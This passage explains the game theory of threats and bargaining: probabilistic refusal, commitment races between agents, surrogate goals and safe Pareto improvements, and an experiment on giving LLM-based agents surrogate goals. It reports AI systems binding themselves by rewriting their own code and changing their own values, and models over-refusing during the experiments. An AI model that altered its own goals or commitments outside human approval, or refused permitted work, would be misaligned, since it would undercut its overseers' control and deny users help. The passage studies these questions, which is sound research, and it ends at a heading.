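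They then play a game in which one child may have to work much harder than the other to earn the sweets. Suppose one child's effort is worth 3 sweets and the other's is worth 1. Dividing the 12 sweets in proportion to effort gives them 9 and 3. Repaying each child's effort first and then splitting the remaining 8 equally gives them 7 and 5. Both methods are easy to defend. If the harder-working child claims 9 and the other thinks 7 is fair, the second child should accept that split with a probability slightly below 7/9.

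The rule depends on a view of what is fair, but it doesn't determine which of these methods is right. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of a fair outcome, and *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the proposed solution from a formal version of logical decision theory. It is therefore open to question whether Samin can rely on the rule to argue that intelligent agents will rarely waste much in conflicts. One critic pointed out that disagreements about fairness could be far larger in complicated disputes than in dividing $10, and that random refusals could then waste almost as much as never giving in. People could reduce these disagreements by adjusting their idea of fairness whenever others often refuse their offers, but others could then refuse on purpose to influence that adjustment. Samin thought that children learning together could reasonably adjust,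 but that adults dealing with strangers probably shouldn't.

### Offers that come back

So far, a refusal has ended the game. In ordinary haggling, the proposer can return with a better offer, and a responder who judges each new offer separately will do very badly.

Suppose he first claims $9, then lowers his claim by $1 each time she refuses, until he agrees to $5. She follows the rule at every step, so she accepts $1 with probability 5/9, $2 with probability 5/8, and so on. Each unfair offer alone is worth $5 to him on average, but he also gets another chance whenever she refuses. Overall, he averages about $8.33 and she averages $1.67.

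She might try to stop this by vowing that, after one refusal, she will consider only fair offers. A commenter on Samin's post showed that this isn't enough. The proposer can first offer a 9 to 1 split, which she accepts about half the time, and then offer 5 to 5 if she refuses. He averages about (½ × $9) + (½ × $5) = $7, and she averages about $3.

In the general formula, *L* is what the proposer gets after a refusal. If he can always come back for an equal split, *L* is $5 instead of nothing. Since *F* is also $5, the highest safe probability of accepting his first offer is zero. Samin likewise recommended rejecting every early offer from someone who improves their offer after a refusal, explaining the policy, and using the lottery only for the last offer.

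This works if the responder can tell which offer is the last. But a buyer may walk away, find that his BATNA is worse than he had thought, and come back with an honest improvement. Either side may also learn more about what the goods are worth. A responder who refuses to reopen the talks loses deals that would benefit both sides, but if she reopens them freely, people will invent reasons to come back. She could estimate how likely the buyer is to return and lower her odds of accepting his first offer to match. If there is an even chance that he will come back with an equal split, *L* is $2.50, and she should accept his claim to $9 less than 39% of the time. But she has to guess how he will behave, and he may act differently once he knows her odds.

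### Making the odds believable

Alice has to know Bob's odds of refusing for them to deter her, but she mustn't be able to predict whether he will refuse a particular threat. If she could, she would threaten him only when he was going to give in. Programs that can read each other's code therefore need a source of randomness that the other side can't inspect.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried this before a yearly performance review. He gave his boss a list of the chances that he would stay in his job: 100% if he got the highest rating, 90% if he got an average one, 70% if he got a below-average one, and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The percentages gave his boss a reason to rate him well, but he hadn't calculated them from what a lower rating would save the company,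 so a low rating might still have saved the company more than it cost.

The employee kept the roll private from his boss because a bad result would have revealed that he was looking for another job. He offered to use a random number generator and give his boss a hash of its seed, which is a short code calculated from the starting number that doesn't reveal the number. If he later disclosed the seed, his boss could check that he hadn't changed it. The boss didn't think this was necessary. A more suspicious boss could also have asked to contribute a number after receiving the hash, so that the employee couldn't choose a seed that gave the result he wanted.

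The employee ran a risk analytics team, where people are used to probabilities, but one reader warned that in most workplaces such a list would look like a nasty trick and could permanently damage trust. Another thought that an optimistic proposer might make a low offer in the hope of getting lucky, when a firm minimum would have made him offer more. A government that rolled dice over a hostage would also face accusations of gambling with lives. In the discussion of Samin's rule, one suggestion was to publish statistics on past decisions instead, and another was to refuse some kinds of threats every time.

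A record of past decisions takes a long time to become convincing. If Bob says he pays at random a third of the time and then pays the first person who threatens him, nobody can tell whether he followed his policy or lost his nerve, whereas a single payment would disprove a claim that he never pays.

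## The objection that threateners can commit too

Samin's rule deters Alice only if she adjusts to Bob's odds of paying. But Bob's policy doesn't depend on hers, and she can likewise commit to threatening him, and to pressing the button if he refuses, whatever his policy is. Sceptics of the case for refusing argue that any reason Bob has to ignore Alice's policy applies equally to her.

### A game between two policies

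Suppose Alice chooses between leaving Bob alone and threatening him with a device she can't switch off. Bob chooses whether he would pay or refuse if she threatened him. Each cell gives what Alice ends up with, then what Bob ends up with.

| | Bob would pay | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |
| Alice doesn't threaten | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

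If neither player randomizes, the game has two equilibria. In one, Alice threatens and Bob pays. She would lose $1,000 by leaving him alone, and he would lose $9,000 by refusing. In the other, Alice leaves Bob alone because he would refuse. She would lose $500 by threatening him, and he wouldn't gain anything by becoming willing to pay, since she isn't threatening him.

A standard way of choosing between equilibria favours Alice. If she threatens Bob, he does better by paying, and if she doesn't, his policy makes no difference. In game theory terms, paying "weakly dominates" refusing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Alice will threaten Bob by mistake, whatever his policy is. Refusing then costs him $100 on average, compared with $10 for paying, so refusing makes sense only if it makes threats less likely.

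All this depends on Alice's device. Without it, she would back down after a refusal, so Bob could safely refuse even if he followed causal decision theory. Only if Alice has bound herself does Bob need a special policy of refusing, and then both rely on plans to lose money. Alice plans to spend $500 carrying out a threat that has already failed, and Bob plans to lose $9,000 by refusing a threat she can no longer withdraw.

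The outcome then depends on what each of them knows when choosing. If Alice learns that Bob will never pay before she sets up the device, she leaves him alone. If Bob learns about the device before he has settled on a policy, he pays. If they both commit themselves without knowing about the other, Alice may end up with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. She might still consider the threat a good gamble, because it earns her an average of $250 if there is an even chance that Bob will pay.

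### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Without a device, Alice would have to be one of Parfit's threat-fulfillers. Gauthier at first thought that such a person could be rational. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), he considered a country that threatens nuclear retaliation. He thought that if the country can expect to do better by sincerely intending to retaliate, even allowing for the chance that deterrence fails, it is rational both to form the intention and to act on it after an attack. By this standard, if Alice had seen an even chance of payment, it would be rational for her to press the button when Bob refused.

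Gauthier gave up this view in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). There he compared what an agent gets by carrying out a plan with what the agent would have had without adopting it. Promises can pass this test. A farmer who promises to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own is still better off after keeping the promise than if he had never made it. Failed threats don't pass. Alice has $9,500 after pressing the button, and she would have had $10,000 if she had never threatened Bob. If she knows that she would back down for this reason, she can't sincerely threaten him.

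Bob also does badly by Gauthier's later test if Alice threatens him anyway, so the test seems to count against people who refuse threats as well as against threateners. He ends up with nothing by refusing, but would have had $9,000 if he had never become a refuser. He could reply that his reputation for refusing has saved him money in the past. But Alice can likewise say she is still $500 ahead after pressing the button on Bob, if someone else has already paid her $1,000.

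Logical decision theory doesn't automatically favour targets either. Fiona refuses because she takes into account the threats that her way of deciding prevents. An Alice who reasoned the same way would take into account the payments that hers brings in. If people can predict whether she would press the button, and pay only when they predict she would, she has a reason to press it when someone unexpectedly refuses.

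### Racing to commit first

If the first commitment decides the outcome, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He called them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reputation to lose. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

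Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other side's commitment, not committing at an earlier time. If Bob vows on Monday never to pay, and Alice sets up her device on Tuesday without having heard about the vow, being a day earlier doesn't help him.

Both sides would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing while it knows very little. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that decide early to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other judges by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could have hoped for. When they meet, they end up at war.

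These rules can conflict. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. Nash's solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first person about $67 and the second about $33, because the most the first could gain is twice the most the second could. If the first person insists on $67 and the second on $50, each is defending a respectable idea of fairness, but their demands add up to $117.

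People seldom get into this kind of trouble, partly because they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily for them she couldn't commit herself to it. Kokotajlo worried that AI systems could bind themselves by changing their own code, and that they might have less reason to care about their reputations. But an agent that can bind itself permanently has more to lose from a foolish commitment, so it should be more careful. Kokotajlo accepted that agents would weigh this, but he still expected them to commit sooner than would be best for everyone.

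### Commitments to ignore commitments

Bob might try to avoid the race by committing to ignore any commitment Alice makes, but she could then commit to ignore that commitment. Suppose Alice can either threaten only people she expects to give in, or threaten everyone. Bob can either refuse every threat, or give in only to a threatener who would have threatened him even if she expected him to refuse.

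| | Bob makes the exception | Bob always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens everyone | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |
| Alice threatens only people she expects to pay | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

These are the same payoffs as before. If Alice ignores predictions, Bob does better by making the exception, and if he makes it, she does better by ignoring predictions. They could adopt policies about these policies, but they would face the same game at every level.

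A commitment with exceptions for anything Bob hasn't thought of yet could lead him to give in. Suppose he promises to refuse "unless I learn something that makes this foolish". He would then have to decide what counts. While thinking about it, he might realize that some threateners will go ahead whatever he does, and give in to them by making an exception.

Another approach is to avoid finding out what the other side has done. In Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. But putting on a blindfold is also a commitment to act on what one already believes, and two blindfolded drivers will crash if each is confident that the other will swerve. Similarly, Bob could stop opening his mail. This would protect him if Alice checks whether her threats can reach him before she sets the device, but not if she has already set it.

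The philosopher Edward McClennen had noticed a related problem with game theory's assumption that a rational player always expects the opponent to have predicted what the player will decide. A player who believes this chooses as if they moved first and the opponent then responded. If both drivers in Chicken think this way, they both go straight and die.

### What each side can expect of the other

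DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that intelligent agents can still end up with an outcome that is bad for everyone, because a gamble can be worth taking beforehand and still turn out badly for both sides. For example, in Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who can't see what the other is doing should go straight if the other is more than about 95% likely to swerve. Two drivers who each put that chance at 96% will therefore both go straight and crash.

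DiGiovanni mainly criticizes the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this would solve the problem only under one of two assumptions, and he finds neither plausible.

The first is that nearly all agents reason so similarly that if one adopts the fair policy, the others will too. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and still understand their situation differently, or rely on different evidence about each other. They can't just converge on the best way to bargain, because that depends on whom they are bargaining with.

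The second assumption is that the other side will take one's policy as given and respond in whatever way suits it best. DiGiovanni pointed out that people who adopt the fair policy refuse to respond this way to the other side's policy, because they don't want to be exploited. They shouldn't be too confident that the other side won't reason the same way.

DiGiovanni raised a similar problem for Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, in which two sides that disagree about fairness settle on a deal that is worse for both than the deal either side considers fair. He agreed that this works once both sides adopt it. But a side that expects its opponent to back down may prefer not to take part. With the procedure in place, a disagreement would no longer lead to a damaging fight, so the opponent could demand more with less risk.

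An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from the beliefs it started with, even after learning more. Some people hoped that such agents would not need to race to commit, because they can work out later what they would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni replied that updatelessness can prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that hadn't thought of another fair way to divide the gains. But if two updateless agents both disregard each other's demands to protect their bargaining power, they are effectively playing a game of Chicken in which neither sees the other's move.

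Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explained this as a trade-off between learning and firmness. A driver who watches the other car, and goes straight only if it swerves, will never crash. But anyone who knows this can win by going straight. A driver who has already decided to go straight can't be exploited this way but may crash. An agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

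Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can learn something and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the real difficulty was deciding in advance when an agent's actions should depend on what it learns. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently, and their policies may conflict. Greater intelligence may not help much if the other side becomes more intelligent too, just as getting better at the board game Go doesn't help a player beat a copy of themselves. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents would easily avoid commitment races and find deals that waste nothing.

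DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflicts, partly because more kinds of agents would accept a fair demand than an extreme one. But he thinks defenders of refusing are too confident that such conflicts won't happen.

### What could break the symmetry

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, made the same objection in a reply to Samin. Targets and threateners both have to decide whether their strategy should depend on the other side's. Either can gain by ignoring the other's strategy if the other responds the way they want, with the threatener leaving the target alone or the target giving in. The Center accepted that other factors might favour one side, but didn't think those favouring targets were strong enough to make threats a minor worry.

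It mentioned in favour of targets that they may be able to cooperate with each other, for example by agreeing to refuse. Threateners also can't count on facing the pure cowards in Kokotajlo's argument. People often resist bullies even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off, and AI systems might learn to do the same. Others may join forces against a known extortionist even before she has threatened them.

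Although both sides may have the same reason to commit, one often has much less to lose. A failed threat costs Alice $500 and Bob $10,000, so she can risk guessing wrong about him much more often than he can about her. She also chooses whom to threaten and when, and she may have set up the device, or handed the button to a proxy, before Bob has thought about threats at all. These advantages are smaller when threats are expensive to carry out.

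When both sides can bind themselves, they don't always end in deadlock. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* follows Schelling and builds an economic model around rival commitments. Commitments hold in the model because backing down carries a penalty, and how firmly the parties can commit depends on their demands. When the penalty is very high, the model predicts a single outcome, which matches a bargaining solution proposed by Ehud Kalai that divides the gains in a fixed proportion. This result is more encouraging for a buyer and a seller who both want a deal than for Bob, because he and Alice have no gains to divide unless the threat itself sets the starting point.

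### Refusing commitments made in the hope of payment

People who defend refusing to give in reply that the target should consider why the threatener made the commitment. Samin compares the threatener to a boulder on the road. A driver should swerve to avoid a real boulder, but Samin thinks drivers shouldn't swerve for someone who made himself as unresponsive as a boulder because he expected them to swerve. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse, because Alice set up the device hoping that he would pay.

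If Bob follows this rule, he doesn't have to commit before Alice does. He can wait until a threat arrives and then ask what led to it. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky would accept an unfair demand with the same probability no matter how early the proposer committed to it. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed.

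The rule works well if Alice sets up the device only when she expects people like Bob to pay. But if she sets it up because she wrongly expects him to pay, he still loses everything by refusing. She gains nothing, so one can say that she hasn't exploited him, but that doesn't reduce his loss.

Alice can also adopt a similar rule. Bob ignores commitments that people make in the hope that he will pay, and Alice could ignore refusals that people adopt in the hope that she will leave them alone. Each rule is useful if the other side gives way, but if both follow their rules, she presses the button. The defenders' answer describes how Bob behaves in the equilibrium without threats, but it doesn't show why he and Alice should end up there rather than in the equilibrium where she threatens and he pays.

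A critic of Yudkowsky made the same point about fairness. A proposer could offer $4 to responders who always accept $4 and nothing to responders who accept it only some of the time. The responder would then do best to drop Yudkowsky's rule. Yudkowsky denied that intelligent agents would compete to outsmart each other like this. He said he would refuse to reward anyone who tried, so they would get nothing. The critic replied that the person refusing loses money too, and asked why most intelligent agents should share Yudkowsky's view of what to refuse.

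Alice and Bob clearly differ, because both keep what they already have if she gives way to his refusal. This is a good reason to take Bob's side. But Alice may accept that she is the threatener and commit to her threat anyway, and in other disputes the parties disagree about what the default is. In Kokotajlo's example, both AI systems follow the defenders' advice by refusing to give in to bullying, but each thinks the other is the bully.

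The defenders therefore assume much of what they need to prove. Their answer would settle the matter if threateners generally made their commitments depend on how targets respond, but the sceptics object that threateners might not. Yudkowsky himself has accepted that there is "some basic structural issue here" that he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and didn't claim to have derived one.

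Later proposals have tried to make the races less dangerous. One would give every commitment a waiting period, after which its maker could confirm or withdraw it in light of what others had done. This could prevent an accidental crash between two drivers who commit at the same moment. But if Alice's waiting period ends before Bob's, she can confirm her threat and leave him to withdraw his refusal, so both would race to get the earlier deadline.

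*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argued that agents could resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the method could stop a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. One version gives the target a surrogate goal, a harmless outcome that a threatener can target instead. The threatener might still commit first, but carrying out the threat would do much less damage.

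## Redirecting a threat to something harmless

If Alice has committed to her threat anyway, Bob can still lose $10,000 by refusing, whether he always refuses or decides by rolling dice. Some researchers doubt that refusal will always work, so they have looked for ways to make a threat harmless even when someone carries it out.

An agent with a surrogate goal dislikes some harmless outcome as much as a real harm. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it a year later in the Center's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, a woman who values her life comes to care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to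 make the sphere instead of to kill her. If she refuses and the threat is carried out, the sphere is made and she survives.

People can't easily choose what they care about, though Baumann suggests that some people's strong feelings about flag burning may work a little like a surrogate goal. A surrogate goal is easier to give to a representative, such as a program or an employee whose pay depends on the outcome.

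### A surrogate for Bob's money

Suppose Bob lets a program decide whether to pay Alice. Pressing the button costs her $500, so he chooses a surrogate in which she burns $500 of her own cash, which costs her the same.

1. Before Alice makes any threat, Bob tells the program to treat her burning $500 as if it cost him $10,000, and he shows her the code.
2. Alice can now threaten to press the button or to burn the cash. Either would cost her $500 and put the same pressure on the program.
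3. She demands $1,000 and threatens to burn the cash. The program is as likely to pay as if she had threatened to press the button.
4. If it refuses, she burns the $500 and Bob keeps his money.

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The program pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| It refuses, and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| It refuses, and Alice burns $500 | $9,500 | $10,000 |

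If the program pays half the time, Alice averages $10,250 with either threat. Bob averages $4,500 if she threatens to press the button and $9,500 if she threatens to burn the cash. Adopting the surrogate therefore gains Bob $5,000 on average and costs Alice nothing, so she has no reason to punish him for it, as she might if he adopted a policy of refusing to pay.

Even with the surrogate, Bob loses the $1,000 when the program pays. If Alice expected the program to take her threat to burn her own money less seriously, she would go back to threatening to press the button. Bob therefore has a reason not to tell the program to refuse, though he may be tempted to because he doesn't really mind if she burns her money.

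Bob can still use a surrogate and refuse some of the time. Under Samin's rule, the program would pay just under a third of the time, whichever threat Alice made. If she threatened him anyway, his average loss would fall from $7,000 to about $333. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate before any policy of refusing, so that a threatener who wants to punish the refusal will aim at the surrogate too.

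### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the instructions that parties give their representatives. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change "safe" because every party is certain to do at least as well as it would have under the original instructions, whatever the outcome would have been.

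In the main example, two countries want the same desert because geologists have found oil there. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. Having an army is always better than not having one, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries will fight a devastating war. The countries' parliaments can't predict what the commissions will demand, but they can tell the commissions to send only political leaders and to treat a clash between the leaders' demands as if it were a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If both demand the desert, the leaders disagree and nobody fights. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion.

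The argument makes two assumptions about the representatives. First, removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't change what they do. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption would fail if a commission became bolder because it knew that no real war could follow.

Agreements of this kind avoid an argument about what would have happened without them. Two drivers in Chicken could avoid a crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who is confident that the other will swerve has no reason to accept the toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe an arrangement that both drivers could accept. The drivers agree beforehand what each pair of moves will lead to, and then each secretly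 writes down a move.

| Moves | Original points | Points under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9 each | −2 each |
| One goes straight, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the relative stakes stay the same and each driver should write down the move they would have made anyway. The extra points come from an option the second driver would never choose alone. If he concedes, the first driver gets 8 points and he gets nothing, but under the agreement the first driver can give some of those points back. If both write "straight", a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise. Removing the crash completely would make "straight" less risky, so they might choose it more often.

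In another version of Chicken, every outcome except a crash gives the drivers 6 points in total, so they have no extra points to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers sell an outsider the right to receive 24 points from them if both write "straight". In that case they avoid the crash, but the payment leaves them as badly off as if they had crashed. An outsider who thinks each driver will write "straight" one time in six should pay up to two-thirds of a point for this right, and the drivers keep the sale price whatever happens.

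Oesterheld and Conitzer's standard compares the new outcome with whatever would have happened otherwise, even if that was extortion. Alice therefore keeps her chance of getting $1,000 from Bob. This makes the surrogate easier for her to accept, but Rawls's complaint about threat advantage applies to this standard as much as to Nash's theory.

### Experiments with language models

A surrogate goal works only if the representative responds to the surrogate as it would to the real harm. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether they could get language models, the programs behind chatbots, to do this. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, ScamCo threatens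 to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. The researchers also included pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before testing them. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore changed the instructions to get more varied responses to real threats and fewer payments in response to pointless ones, such as pineapple pizzas.

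They then compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples of the responses they wanted.
- **Three steps:** one prompt asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, another asked the model to rewrite it as the matching real threat, and a third asked for a response without mentioning surrogates.
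- **Three steps with a trained translator:** they also fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the real one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was close behind, and simple prompting did much worse. One advantage of the three-step method is that the model choosing the response is never told that the threat is harmless. But GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

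A representative that hates burning money might also try to stop it when nobody is making a threat. For example, it might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers checked for this with 1,216 scenarios without threats. The table gives approximate changes in how often the models acted to stop money from burning.

| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Change when nobody makes a threat |
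|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without reasoning first | Poor | Over 10 percentage points |
| Prompting, with reasoning first | Poor | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Nearly as close | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Simple prompting also made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. It didn't lower GPT-4's scores. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favoured the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

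All of these models are now well behind the best available. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The scenarios also made the job unusually easy, because the representative could only give in or refuse. A real business threatened with negative advertisements might run positive ones in response, and it's unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The threats were fixed text, so the experiments didn't test whether a real threatener would choose the surrogate.

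### Whether threateners would use the surrogate

Alice will aim at the surrogate only if she believes that Bob's program cares about it. Bob would like her to believe this even if it's false, because she would then make threats that don't work. If she thinks he is lying, she will threaten to press the button, and he is no better off than without a surrogate. He should announce the surrogate before adopting it, because afterwards he has a reason to keep it secret.

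Programs that can inspect each other's code could make this easier. But that transparency can also make aggressive commitments more credible, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards.

Alice also needs to know that the surrogate will last. Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that an agent that really cares about platinum spheres would have a reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to stop caring about them. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals. He added that an updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking threats against the surrogate seriously.

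Even if Alice believes Bob, she is only indifferent between the two threats, so she might make both at once to put more pressure on the program. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that can grow, such as a sphere that is worse the larger it is, so that a threatener can escalate harmlessly. Bob could also make the program slightly less willing to pay when Alice threatens to press the button. But if she ignored the surrogate anyway, the program would be more likely to refuse when Bob's real money was at risk.

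Bob also has to choose a surrogate that costs Alice about as much as pressing the button. Suppose the program pays a quarter of the time, so that threatening to press the button loses her $125 on average. If Bob wrongly thinks that pressing costs her $800 and makes burning $800 the surrogate, she will prefer the button. If he thinks it costs $200 and makes burning $200 the surrogate, threatening him earns her $100 on average, so she now has reason to make a threat she wouldn't otherwise have made.

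Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies this kind of uncertainty as a major obstacle. His *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who privately knows how burdensome each threat would be to carry out, including any damage to its reputation. Threats against a surrogate that suits one threatener may be too easy or too burdensome for another to carry out. A surrogate would do nothing to stop the strong bandits, who profit from killing the farmers and wouldn't accept a harmless substitute.

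### Whether cheaper failures lead to higher demands

When a failed negotiation does less harm, people may bargain more aggressively, just as people with insurance may take more risks. Suppose that in Samin's version of Chicken, a harmless outcome worth nothing to either driver replaces the crash, and both drivers know this when they choose their moves. Going straight is now always better than swerving, so both go straight. One of them could then have a real crash with a driver who never joined the arrangement.

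The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two conditions that could prevent this. Under "participation independence", an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. "Foreknowledge independence" also requires this to be the amount the agent would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% of a disputed resource either way meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

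If it is, Bob should give his program the surrogate before anyone decides how the program will bargain. The program would then have its own reason to avoid provoking Alice into burning her money. If Bob sets the program's policy afterwards, knowing that the surrogate can't hurt him, he may make the program too stubborn.

### Whether both sides would agree

Bob can adopt a surrogate alone, but the two countries have to adopt the same arrangement. Each country might hold out for a version that suits it better, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found signs of this when they tested randomly generated games. Allowing payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements more common, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use.

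*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two assistants are arranging a meeting between their employers. The first time slot gives the first assistant's employer 3 points and the second's 1. The second slot reverses these payoffs, and the third gives each employer 1 point. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing.

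The assistants can keep these demands but add an instruction to renegotiate if the demands clash. Each then lists the alternatives it would accept, and they choose one that is on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, neither side expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee each side the worst payoff it could get from any efficient agreement. Here that is 1 point each, which is what each would get by giving in completely. They also showed that the guarantee can't generally be higher, because the sides may still disagree about how to divide further gains.

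In the earlier game between Alice's and Bob's policies, the same rule would guarantee $10,000 to Alice and $9,000 to Bob. Bob would avoid losing everything but might still end up $1,000 worse off than if Alice had left him alone.

The result depends on each side believing that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible, since an opponent has little reason to punish an offer that can only help it. But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that an opponent might demand more from anyone known to renegotiate, without looking at the details of their program. It also says that the proposed procedure needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The proof also assumes that both sides commit independently, so it doesn't cover a threatener who announces a commitment first to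 influence the target. The Center has found in unpublished work that the main argument may not need this assumption, but it hasn't yet checked the details.

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against other dangers, but it could stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal when no one is available to approve the change.

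## Threats from third parties, through proxies and before an audience

So far Alice has threatened Bob to get something from him, and nobody else has been involved. But an outsider may threaten one side of a deal between two other people. A threatener may also get someone else to do the punishing, or punish one target to frighten the rest. In each case, a target who refuses can still be harmed, even with a firm reputation for refusing.

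### An outsider threatens one side of a deal

Suppose Bob owns a painting that is worth nothing to him and $100 to Dana. Neither gains anything without a sale, so a price of $50 splits the gain equally. Alice threatens to do $60 of damage to Bob's property if he sells to Dana, which would cost her $10.

Bob might ask Dana to treat the damage as a cost of selling, as if a storm were going to cause it. The sale would then gain them only $40 in total, and Dana would have to pay $80 for each of them to gain $20. Dana might reply that they should both ignore Alice. If Alice knows they will, and her only aim was to influence them, she gains nothing by threatening Bob, so she leaves him alone and Bob and Dana trade at $50.

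| | Price | Bob gains | Dana gains | Alice gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore Alice, and she makes no threat | $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| They count the damage, and she does it | $80 | $20 | $20 | −$10 |
| They ignore Alice, and she does it anyway | $50 | −$10 | $50 | −$10 |
| Bob pays Alice $10 to pretend | $80 | $70 | $20 | $10 |

The last row shows why Dana should be careful about accepting such costs. If she always did, Bob could hire someone to threaten him. Alice could even make a real commitment to damage his property if he accepts less than $80. Dana would still gain $20 by paying $80, so she would pay, and Alice would never have to damage anything. Here the seller uses the same trick as the house buyer who made a $5,000 bet with a third party.

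Dana should count the damage if Alice would cause it anyway. Suppose Alice rents Bob's whole collection and will go to another owner if he breaks it up, because she has no use for an incomplete set. Bob would lose $60 of income even if he and Dana ignored her. If Dana still insisted on paying $50, Bob would lose $10 by selling, so he would keep the painting and Dana would miss a gain of $20.

If Alice wants to prevent the sale and Bob is sure she will carry out her threat, Dana's refusal to pay more than $50 gives Alice what she wants. At $80, the sale would go ahead and Alice would be $10 poorer. Dana's refusal to compensate Bob works only if Alice learns of it early enough to give up the threat, and if Bob is willing to ignore her too.

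### Threats that work through someone else

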